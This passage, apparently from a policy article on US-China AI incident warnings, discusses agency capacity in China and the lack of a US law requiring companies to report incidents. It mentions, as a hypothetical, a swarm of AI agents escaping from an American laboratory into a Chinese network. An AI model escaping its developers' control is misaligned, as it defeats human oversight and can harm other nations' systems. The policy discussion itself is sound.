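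Each government must learn of an incident before it can use the channel to warn the other. China has broad power over its companies, but it has split the job among several agencies. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian version of Lee and Hedlin's article, adds that some of these agencies lack technical skill, while many of the best experts work in private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models or logs. In the United States, the experts work inside the companies. If another swarm of agents escaped from an American laboratory into a Chinese network, the US government could warn China only after the company reported the escape, which no federal law specifically requires it to do.
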